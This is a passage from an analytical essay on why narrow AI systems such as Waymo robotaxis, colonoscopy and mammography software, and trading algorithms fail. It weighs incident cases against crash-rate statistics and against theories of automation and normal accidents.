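The car had been right to stop, and it would have stayed within the law if nobody had answered its question. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered wrongly. The image may have been poor, or the agent may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus's signals were off. MITRE's *The Cult of AI* uses the term "lost context" for one hazard of such arrangements, in which people who step in after a machine has made most of the decisions lack information they would normally rely on. A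 driver at the scene could have looked at the bus for as long as necessary, but the agent had to answer from more than a thousand miles away.

The design also gave the two possible mistakes equal weight. If the agent wrongly says "yes", the car waits until the bus leaves, but a wrong "no" could kill a child. It would be safer to let one agent keep the car stopped but require two to agree before it passes a possible school bus. If both agents looked at the same bad image, they could make the same mistake, so it might be better still for the car to wait until the bus drives away.

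### A limit that Waymo refused

Before the January incident, Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., KSAT reports. CNA's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* describes the request as applying around schools, until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. This limit would not have relied on the software to recognise a bus or on an agent to interpret an image, and the 12 January incident happened well within the proposed hours.

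A citywide halt would have removed the service for more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT that, with the November updates, the cars performed better than human drivers around school buses. If that was correct, a halt could have replaced some Waymo trips with more dangerous ones. But the district said five incidents had occurred in November after an earlier software update, which was a reason to wait for more evidence. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stand down after its cars have repeatedly broken a traffic law. He points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars, which would have cost money but kept the service running.

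A further incident on 14 January involved a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but school buses run much less over the summer and a car can pass a bus without being cited.

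NHTSA has yet to establish the causes, but the January case suggests one reason the incidents continued. The November update dealt with cars that moved off because of the rule about blocking priority vehicles, but the car on 12 January moved off because a person told it that the signals were inactive. Waymo had removed one cause of its cars passing school buses, much as Knight had fixed one source of bad orders after its loss in 2011. A limit on when or where the cars could drive would also have guarded against causes that Waymo had not found.

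### Bainbridge's argument about human operators

Designers who cannot make a system safe in every situation often ask a person to handle the rest. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this can make the problems with human operators worse. She was a psychologist writing about industrial plants, such as those where computers had taken over the routine control of a process. Inner Airmanship (2018) quotes several steps of her argument, and Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains others. It runs roughly as follows:

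1. Designers see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble.
2. Designers leave operators the tasks that they cannot work out how to automate. The easy parts have gone, so the remaining work can be harder, and designers may give little thought to supporting it.
3. The remaining work often consists of watching the system and taking over if it fails. People need time to switch from watching to controlling.
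4. Skills deteriorate when people do not use them, so an operator who has to take over will be out of practice.

Clark, summarizing Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, quotes her conclusion that a more advanced control system may make the operator's contribution more crucial. Operators have less to do on a normal day, but they must handle the few situations that the designers could not automate. They therefore need more training than before, although automation seems to reduce the need for it.

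The driving and trading cases support most of this. Knight's staff faced the results of a design decision from 2005. The Austin agent got a question that the car's software could not settle. The Tempe operator, who looked up from her phone about a second before the impact, had no time to switch from watching to driving. However, a few accidents cannot show how often human supervisors fail, because nobody investigates the many more times they step in successfully.

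Designers can also avoid part of the problem Bainbridge describes by not asking anyone to take over. Waymo's cars are supposed to come to a safe stop by themselves when something fails. Remote staff still answer questions, so her point about leftover tasks applies to them, but they do not have to take the wheel within two seconds. Bainbridge's claim that skills fade is the easiest to test with numbers, and the best recent evidence comes from medicine.

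### Skill loss and automation bias among doctors

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can now mark suspicious areas on the screen during the procedure. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software after they had started using it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* reports the results for 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

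Other explanations are possible. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors or patients at random, so differences in the patients or the season may have affected the result. Doctors may also have used the software more for some kinds of patient than others. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have become less attentive when they expected help. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a comment from early 2026, advises caution about the finding. The review found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI.

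Even if the whole drop is real, the software may be worth using. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* describes a Danish trial with 795 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with the software and 46.6% without it. That is a gain of 12.5 points, compared with a loss of 6 points in Poland when the software was off. If a hospital uses the software in a share s of its procedures, the overall change in its detection rate is

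12.5s − 6(1 − s),

which is positive when s is above about 0.32. Taking both results at face value, the hospital comes out ahead if it uses the software in more than about a third of its colonoscopies. This is only a rough guide, since the Danish patients had far more adenomas to begin with, and a higher detection rate does not guarantee fewer deaths from cancer.

A hospital could try to preserve its doctors' skills by turning the software off for one procedure in ten. The hospital would also learn whether their unassisted performance was declining. Based on the Danish figures, doctors would miss adenomas that the software would have helped them find in about 12 of every 1,000 patients. Practice on recorded procedures might avoid these misses, if it preserves the same skill.

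While the software is on, supervisors can show *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over correct evidence against it. They then make errors similar to the system's, like the check that uses the delivery robot's map. Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors who could have corrected the cost-based ranking of patients hardly changed who got extra care. Automation bias could explain this, but so could a lack of time or information. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the decisions of doctors who saw the scores with those of doctors who had the same records but no scores.

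### What it costs to stop a system that was right

An outer limit will sometimes stop a system that was working properly. Suppose a needless stop costs C, and letting a real failure continue costs L. If p is the probability that the system is failing when it reaches the limit, stopping is better on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

p > C / (C + L).

As an invented example, suppose a needless ten-minute halt costs a broker $200,000 in lost business, and a runaway router would lose it $100 million. Halting is worthwhile if the probability of a real failure is above 0.2%, so the broker should accept almost 500 needless halts for each real failure it stops. A car on a fast road is different because stopping is itself dangerous. If a needless stop does a quarter as much harm as driving on into a real hazard, the car should stop only when the probability of a real hazard is above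 20%.

The harm a stop can do also depends on how many systems stop at once. During the San Francisco power cut, stalled Waymo cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. Head Topics is a news aggregator, and its account of the January bus incident differs from the NTSB's, so these figures need confirmation. In a market, a limit that protects one firm also removes that firm's buy orders, so prices can fall further if many firms reach their limits at the same time.

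People may loosen or remove a limit that stops a system too often. Staff who have to restart a router several times a week will be tempted to do so, and Uber delayed its cars' emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. Knight could have avoided most of this problem with a loose limit, since its router went so far beyond normal trading that even a $50 million limit would have stopped it. A loose limit would not have helped in Austin, where even one car passing one bus is a failure.

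The people who lose out when a system is stopped are often not the people the stop protects. If Waymo had accepted the school district's request, it would have lost fares and its passengers would have lost rides, while children getting on and off buses would have benefited. A company that considers mainly its own interests will therefore tend to stop its system too rarely. This is a good reason for regulators to require some limits, as the market access rule does for brokers, whose errors can also cost other investors money.

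## How these systems compare with people and with what they replace

Stopping a system protects people only if whatever replaces it is safer. When Waymo refused to halt its cars during Austin's school runs, it argued that people drive worse around school buses. Defenders of narrow AI systems could make a similar argument about most failures. Investigators, regulators and researchers write about these cases because something went wrong, so the best-known ones may be a few striking exceptions from systems that usually do better than people.

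### A list of failures has no denominator

A count of failures can mislead unless we also know how many times the failure could have happened. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more cars on the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). But the newspaper's analysis of federal data shows that crashes per million miles are falling.

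People also fail when a situation is unusual. In Austin, five other vehicles passed the same stopped school bus as the Waymo car. In Tempe, an attentive person would probably have seen the pedestrian in time, but Uber's safety driver was watching television.

The objection is right that we can't tell from Tempe, San Francisco and the flash crash how often driving or trading systems fail in this way. But one well-documented case is enough to show how a failure works. A list compiled from news reports would also miss most failures like the bias in the hospital software that ranked patients by cost. That software caused no accident for anyone to investigate, and outsiders learned about the bias because researchers obtained its inputs and predictions.

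A fair comparison divides each side's harms by the same measure of exposure, such as miles driven or patients screened. It covers the same conditions, since a fleet that never drives in snow should get no credit for avoiding crashes on ice. It also counts the same outcomes, which is difficult when robotaxi companies must report minor scrapes that most drivers would not. It includes harm to third parties, such as a patient in an ambulance stuck behind a stalled car. Researchers must also decide whom to compare the system with, because a robotaxi might do better than the average driver but worse than a careful one.

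### Waymo's crash rates

The largest comparison comes from Waymo and covers 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers weight the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They count every crash in which the Waymo car made contact with something while in traffic, whoever was at fault.

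Waymo's cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were also in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. They were in about three of these most serious crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 58. The table lists the injury crashes by type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
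| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles travelling side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

About half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars still have are rear-end crashes. In most of these, another driver probably hit the Waymo car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint on federal crash reports from all the robotaxi companies, estimates that in the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. The ratio for human drivers is one to one. Driverless cars may provoke some of these collisions if they brake abruptly,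 which would make their record look better than it is. Jang found no sign of this in the data, though the test was indirect.

The obvious criticism is that Waymo did the study. It publishes its crash lists and mileage so that others can check the results. Its methods come from peer-reviewed papers such as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, but its own staff wrote much of that research.

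The best independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation that American insurers fund. The study covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. It uses the companies' crash reports and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, based on a small sample.

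This result depends on the researchers' judgement that only 22% of the 736 crashes they considered were reportable. Waymo's true rate would equal the human rate only if they had missed about two-thirds of its reportable crashes. Jang used a language model to apply a similar standard and classed 26.8% of the same kind of reports as certainly or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be about 60% below the human rate.

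A harder problem for both researchers is that the companies write the reports. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. Given only the company's description, the language model identified 7 of them. But people leave around half of all crashes unreported, while companies report nearly all of theirs, which makes human drivers look safer in a comparison like the IIHS one.

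Other criticisms concern the benchmark. Waymo's researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction would be about three-quarters instead of 82%. Waymo's cars are also often empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. In Jang's data, someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious crashes involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving a human driver. Counting only driverless cars with people in them raises the first figure to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Empty cars do not explain why Waymo injures so few pedestrians, or why its airbags go off so rarely, since airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

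The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo's researchers say they cannot calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles those drivers cover. If impairment and distraction caused half of the human injury crashes, removing those crashes would leave a human rate of about 1.9 per million miles, still nearly three times Waymo's. I would not put much weight on the exact percentages, but the finding that these cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets looks solid.

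The comparison covers only Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. It is also weak evidence about deaths. Nearly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, over about 3.2 trillion miles. At that rate, 271 million miles of ordinary driving would lead to three or four deaths, which is too few to distinguish a moderate improvement from luck. Waymo also does not report deaths separately.

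### Harms that a crash rate leaves out

A car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds to Waymo's mileage but not to its crashes, so it slightly lowers the crash rate. The cars that stalled during the San Francisco power cut affected the rate only if something hit them. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that robotaxis in San Francisco repeatedly blocked first responders' vehicles and snarled traffic. These statistics would not include the death of a patient whose ambulance was late, or a crash between two other cars that swerved to avoid a Waymo car if neither touched it.

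Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, where some of its most worrying recent failures occurred. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then suspended all its freeway rides. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the state had already imposed a restriction, and that Waymo had taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. Waymo said the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but they still put workers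 in danger. A regulator relying on crash rates would not see that danger until a car hit someone.

Human drivers also block ambulances, enter construction zones and pass stopped school buses, so leaving these events out of the comparison does not necessarily exaggerate Waymo's advantage. To find out, researchers would need rates for both Waymo and human drivers, such as minutes of delay to emergency vehicles per million miles, and I know of no such figures. Koopman rejects Waymo's claim about school buses. He believes the available data suggest that Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse than human drivers around school buses, but he gives no calculation.

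### Santa Monica: the same speed or a careful speed?

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit her and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

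Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) claims that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit.

Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that the model begins when the child becomes visible, so it compares how quickly the car and a person would react but takes their speed at that moment as given. A careful driver would have slowed down earlier because the stopped vehicles were likely to be hiding children. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

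A rough calculation shows how much the starting speed matters. Braking at a steady rate over a fixed distance reduces the square of a vehicle's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. By Waymo's figures, its car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253. A car that started at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl, because 15² is only 225. Waymo's imagined human driver slowed from 17 mph to 14 mph, a reduction of 17² − 14² = 93. At a starting speed of 10 mph, that driver would have hit her at under 3 mph, or missed her, since a slower car also covers less ground while the driver reacts. These estimates assume that the girl appeared when the car was the same distance away.

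Both sides can therefore be right. Waymo's car probably did better than a person would have at 17 mph, but worse than a person would have at 10 mph. At 15 mph, it would have done better than either. The speed limit was 25 mph where the collision happened, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

We don't know how people usually drive on that street. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, a University of San Francisco researcher, Riggs, defended the car, pointing out that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit and many human drivers in school zones do not. If most parents drive past the queue at 25 mph, Waymo's car was safer than a typical driver there. The car was also going well below the limit, but that may have been either deliberate caution or because it was still speeding up after the turn.

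NHTSA, the road safety regulator, is investigating the question that Koopman raised. It opened *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the time of day, the other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The NTSB has published only its preliminary account, dated 3 March 2026, and has not named a cause. If investigators conclude that the car should have been going slower, the collision will fit the three conditions well, because the car reacted quickly once the child was visible but did not allow enough for children who might be hidden from view.

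### Breast screening in Sweden

Medicine offers a much cleaner comparison because researchers can assign patients at random. The MASAI trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026), tested a narrow system in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Normally two radiologists examine every woman's X-rays. For half of the 105,934 women in the trial, software first scored the images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist examined images scored 1 to 9 and two examined those scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas.

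The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cancers against 93. The 12% in AusDoc's headline comes from this difference, but a gap of 11 cases could easily be chance. The researchers designed the trial to test *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, and screening with the software met that standard.

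In a randomized trial, AI-supported mammography performed at least as well as standard double reading. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and screening detected 29% more cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* reports that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% while specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so finding more cancers did not lead to more false alarms.

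The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, but the software group had only 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 in the following two years. Because the women were assigned at random, the two groups should have had nearly the same number of cancers to begin with. The next screening would probably have caught some of the extra cancers, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused trouble, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment. The trial's results so far don't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind. It is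 encouraging that the software group had 21% fewer large interval cancers and 27% fewer of the more aggressive types.

Several features of the task made success measurable. Each woman is screened on a known date, and the software does one job at that point. A missed cancer is usually found later, whatever score the software gave. By contrast, whether a patient counts as having sepsis can depend on whether a doctor ordered antibiotics, which an alarm may influence. The trial also tested the whole arrangement, including the use of one radiologist instead of two, so it would have detected harm from radiologists trusting a low score too much. Like the trials of sepsis alerts, it measured what happened to patients. It also compared the software with the actual alternative, a second human reader, whose mistakes appeared in the same statistics.

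According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results. (The headline is wrong, since the article describes the number of interval cancers as comparable.) The trial tested one commercial product in one country, where two readers normally checked each mammogram. A hospital with different machines or fewer experienced radiologists might get different results, for the same reasons that Zech's pneumonia networks did worse in Indiana. It would also need to keep checking whether its radiologists lose skill, since two years is too short to tell.

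### Trading costs in calm and stressed markets

For trading, the usual measure of benefit is the *spread*, the gap between market makers' buying and selling prices. A narrower spread makes trading cheaper for everyone else.

The best-known evidence that algorithms narrow spreads is *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, which Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld published in the Journal of Finance in 2011. The researchers studied a change at the New York Stock Exchange, which began publishing new price quotes automatically in 2003. The change helped algorithms, which need up-to-date prices, and the exchange introduced it for different stocks at different times. This helped the researchers separate the effect of algorithms on spreads from the possibility that algorithms prefer stocks that are already cheap to trade. As algorithmic trading increased, spreads narrowed,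 most clearly for large companies' shares.

Hendershott and his colleagues studied a period when share prices were generally rising, and they left open whether algorithms would be as helpful in a falling market. They suggested that firms might switch off their machines, and compared this with the dealers who would not answer their phones during the crash of 1987. The comparison matters for the selection objection because human market makers also promise liquidity on ordinary days and withdraw it when investors most need it. The disappearance of buyers in May 2010 is therefore not enough to show that algorithms made markets worse.

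In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues found that when a single stock's price moved violently, high-frequency traders on average traded against the movement, which helped to steady the price. When several stocks moved violently at the same time, the same traders on balance took liquidity instead of supplying it. The researchers found little evidence that these traders caused the extreme movements. This fits Kirilenko and colleagues' finding that high-frequency traders did not start the flash crash but made it worse.

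A test on single stocks would therefore have produced a reassuring result that did not hold for the whole market. The benefits and losses also fall on different people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that algorithms narrow a stock's spread from two cents to one. An investor who buys 100 shares and later sells them saves a dollar. If the stock is worth $40 before and after a brief crash, and his stop-loss order sells 100 shares at $28 during it, he loses $1,200. He would have to buy and sell 100 shares 1,200 times to save that much. Someone who trades constantly and never places a stop-loss order gets the savings without that loss.

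### Average benefit with a rare failure

A system can be much better than people on average and much worse in one kind of situation. In an invented example covering 100 million miles of driving, 2 million miles involve something unusual, such as roadworks or a stopped school bus. People have four injury crashes per million miles in both ordinary and unusual situations. The system has 0.5 per million miles in ordinary situations but 20 per million, five times the human rate, in unusual ones.

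| | Miles | Crashes with human drivers | Crashes with the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary driving | 98 million | 392 | 49 |
| Unusual situations | 2 million | 8 | 40 |
| Total | 100 million | 400 | 89 |

The system prevents 311 crashes, a reduction of 78%, so replacing it with human drivers would be a serious mistake. But in unusual situations it causes 32 more crashes than people would. Its owners would prevent those extra crashes if they could make it drive as well as a person there. People who cite the average and people who cite the failures are often answering different questions. The average helps us decide whether the cars should be on the road at all. To decide whether they should drive past a school at drop-off time, or how fast, we should compare the present system with the same system under that kind of restriction.

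The advantage also depends on how often the unusual situations arise. If they rose from 2% to about 18% of the miles, the system would crash as often as people do, even with the same software. A company that moves into a new city, or from streets to freeways, cannot assume that its average crash rate will stay the same.

A good average can also come from a record too short to include the worst failure. After 271 million miles without one kind of disaster, its true rate could still be as high as one every 90 million miles, at the usual 95% confidence level. That possibility hardly changes the comparison with human drivers if the disaster kills one person, but could change it a great deal if the disaster is a faulty update that affects thousands of cars on the same day.

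In trading, one day of heavy losses can end the business. A firm that makes $1 million a day for 999 days and loses $460 million on the next, the amount Knight Capital lost in one day, is $539 million ahead overall. But if the loss comes on the hundredth day, the firm has made only $99 million by then and may not survive to earn the rest.

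## Why the failures recur

Waymo corrected the rule that sent its cars past school buses, and two months later a car passed one for a different reason. Cases like this suggest an argument that such failures will keep happening:

1. People build a narrow AI system for one task and judge it by a limited set of measurements.
2. The situations it meets contain things that affect whether the outcome is good but are missing from those measurements.
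3. The system gives those things no weight.
4. Developers and buyers use the measurements to decide whether to release or buy the system, so they discover what is missing only when it is in use.
5. The system works fast and in many places, so it can do a lot of harm before anyone corrects it.

If all five premises are true, developers can expect new failures even after repairing every one they know about. The argument does not establish how often new failures will occur, and a system that has them could still do much less harm than the people it replaces.

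### Objections to the premises

Human drivers also qualify on limited evidence, since a test of less than an hour allows them to drive for decades. This works because people have so much in common that a learner who brakes for a dog during the test will almost certainly brake for a child. The same inference is weaker for software, because two models with equal test scores can behave differently in situations the test left out, like the two pneumonia models, one of which relied on a shadow and the other on a printed mark.

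More testing helps, but the amount needed grows quickly as the required reliability rises. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels unusual driving data, told Tech Brew (2026) that carmakers had learned that the standard they had to meet was closer to 99.997% than 99.9%. To be 95% confident that a system is right at least 99.9% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 randomly chosen cases without an error. For 99.997%, the number is about 100,000. Even then, the result applies only to the places and conditions those cases came from.

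Most of what a measure omits is harmless. The premise holds even if only a few omissions matter, but the number that matter varies greatly between tasks. We should expect fewer failures in a self-contained task like breast screening than in driving or trading, where other people react to what the system does.

Developers can also search for omissions before release. Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, accept that designers will not think of most of the unusual situations a car might encounter. They propose using AI to search footage from traffic cameras in hundreds of cities for sudden swerves, changes of speed or unusual use of the horn. Developers could then simulate those incidents. The search would probably find many people crossing outside crosswalks, and perhaps a pedestrian thrown from one car's path into another's. A similar search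 of hospital records would be less likely to expose software that uses cost as a proxy for need, because no single patient's case looks unusual.

More precisely, a system gives things omitted from its objective no separate weight, but it may still protect some of them indirectly. Some improve along with the objective, and a system that learns from recordings of human drivers may copy cautious habits that no engineer wrote down. This protection is a side effect, and it can disappear if the system keeps optimising, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model shows.

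Some developers and hospitals look beyond the main measure before relying on a system. Hospitals in Massachusetts ran Epic's sepsis model silently, and Google's researchers watched nurses use the eye-screening tool in Thailand. These studies found problems before any known serious harm, so owners do not have to wait for an accident to find them. But such studies may not be done early. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and the Michigan evaluation came out three years later.

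Cummings describes one way people come to trust a system too soon. Since the 1970s, NASA has rated new equipment on a scale of technology readiness levels. The scale now has nine levels, and their definitions do not mention software. Versions of the Boeing 737 had been flying for over fifty years, so the aircraft was at level nine. People assumed that the new control software in the 737 MAX did not need separate treatment, although Cummings puts that software at level five or six. Regulators grounded the MAX after two fatal crashes. Self-driving car companies can make a similar mistake if they treat a smooth demonstration on a well-marked road on a sunny day as a sign that a car is ready for all other conditions.

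The best objection to the premise about speed and scale is that they also help with corrections. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks, and nobody could retrain 3,000 drivers that fast. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) points out that if a person and a model have the same error rate, the faster one makes more errors in the same time. But whether it makes more errors in total before a correction depends on how people discover the problem.

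Suppose a clerk makes 50 decisions a day and a program makes 50,000, and both get 2% wrong. The clerk makes one error a day and the program makes 1,000. If the office checks results every 30 days, the clerk will have made 30 errors by the first check and the program 30,000. If the office instead notices a problem after 300 errors, each will have made 300, but the program will have taken about seven hours and the clerk ten months. People notice car crashes more or less as they happen, so a large fleet may reveal a fault early. No patient could see that the cost-based software had given a place to someone healthier, so in that case more use mostly meant more harm.

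### Four explanations and their remedies

The premises describe how an omission leads to harm. There are four main explanations for why people keep leaving important things out, and each implies a different remedy.

| Explanation | Why the system fails | Implied remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing common sense | It lacks the general knowledge people use to interpret unfamiliar situations | Broader knowledge of the world |
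| Incomplete objective | It pursues a quantity that leaves out something its owner values | A better objective, even with the same knowledge |
| Interacting parts and organisations | Parts that work individually combine badly | Analysis of the whole arrangement, and looser links between its parts |
| Incentives | The people who choose the measure do not bear the harm | Making them pay for it |

Cummings favours the explanation based on common sense. She distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from the senses, from top-down reasoning, which uses expectations to fill in what is missing. A driver who sees a lane marking disappear under snow can infer where it goes. Cummings argues that machine learning lacks this ability, so engineers have to collect more examples whenever they find a new gap. If she is right, software will keep a car in its lane on a clear day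 but struggle with conflicting signs or another driver's intentions.

Igal Raichelgauz of Autobrains, which develops driving software, gives a similar explanation in CTech for Waymo's recalls over floods and freeway construction zones. He writes that an experienced driver knows that standing water may hide a washed-out road and that a construction barrier means "do not enter".

A lack of common sense is less convincing as an explanation for all the driving failures. Tech Brew notes that many of the situations that cause trouble for robotaxis, including school buses, are too common to count as edge cases. The remote agent who wrongly told the Waymo car in Austin that the bus's signals were off had plenty of general knowledge. Waymo's low injury rate also suggests that a car can drive well without much human-like reasoning, although Cummings concedes that most driving may need little of it.

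The explanation is weakest for the hospital software that predicted costs. A better understanding of illness would have helped it predict costs more accurately, but it would still have ranked patients by the wrong quantity. This case is the best evidence that incomplete objectives cause failures, because Obermeyer and colleagues nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group by changing what the model predicted.

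An incomplete objective does not explain why pneumonia networks failed in Indiana, since their developers had trained them to predict the right thing. It also explains little about the Tempe crash, where the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. Attributing every bad outcome to a term missing from some objective would fit any failure, so it would not help us predict when one will occur.

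### Normal accidents and the systems approach

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of *normal accidents* after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains the two properties on which the theory depends. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators may not see or understand at the time. It is *tightly coupled* if a change in one part quickly affects the others. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, and concluded that people should not build such a system if an accident would be extremely serious.

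Perrow did not think safety devices could solve the problem, because they add complexity. In 1966, at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Bianchi and colleagues apply Perrow's theory to AI. In 2023 they considered AI models complex but not yet tightly coupled, and expected the coupling to tighten as people connected them to one another. They suggest keeping the coupling loose by asking users to confirm actions. This could work if each passenger confirms what their own car does. But during the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars all relied on the same staff to answer their confirmation requests, so the safety check linked cars that would otherwise have acted separately.

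Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, shares Perrow's interest in how parts interact but distinguishes safety from reliability. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* uses the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced spurious signals, as expected, when they deployed during the descent. The software treated the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines, so the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, so making either more reliable would not have helped.

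Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups (redundancy). Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart that they can usually correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. Engineers can even limit the damage from an accident without predicting its cause, as when they put lifeboats on a ship.

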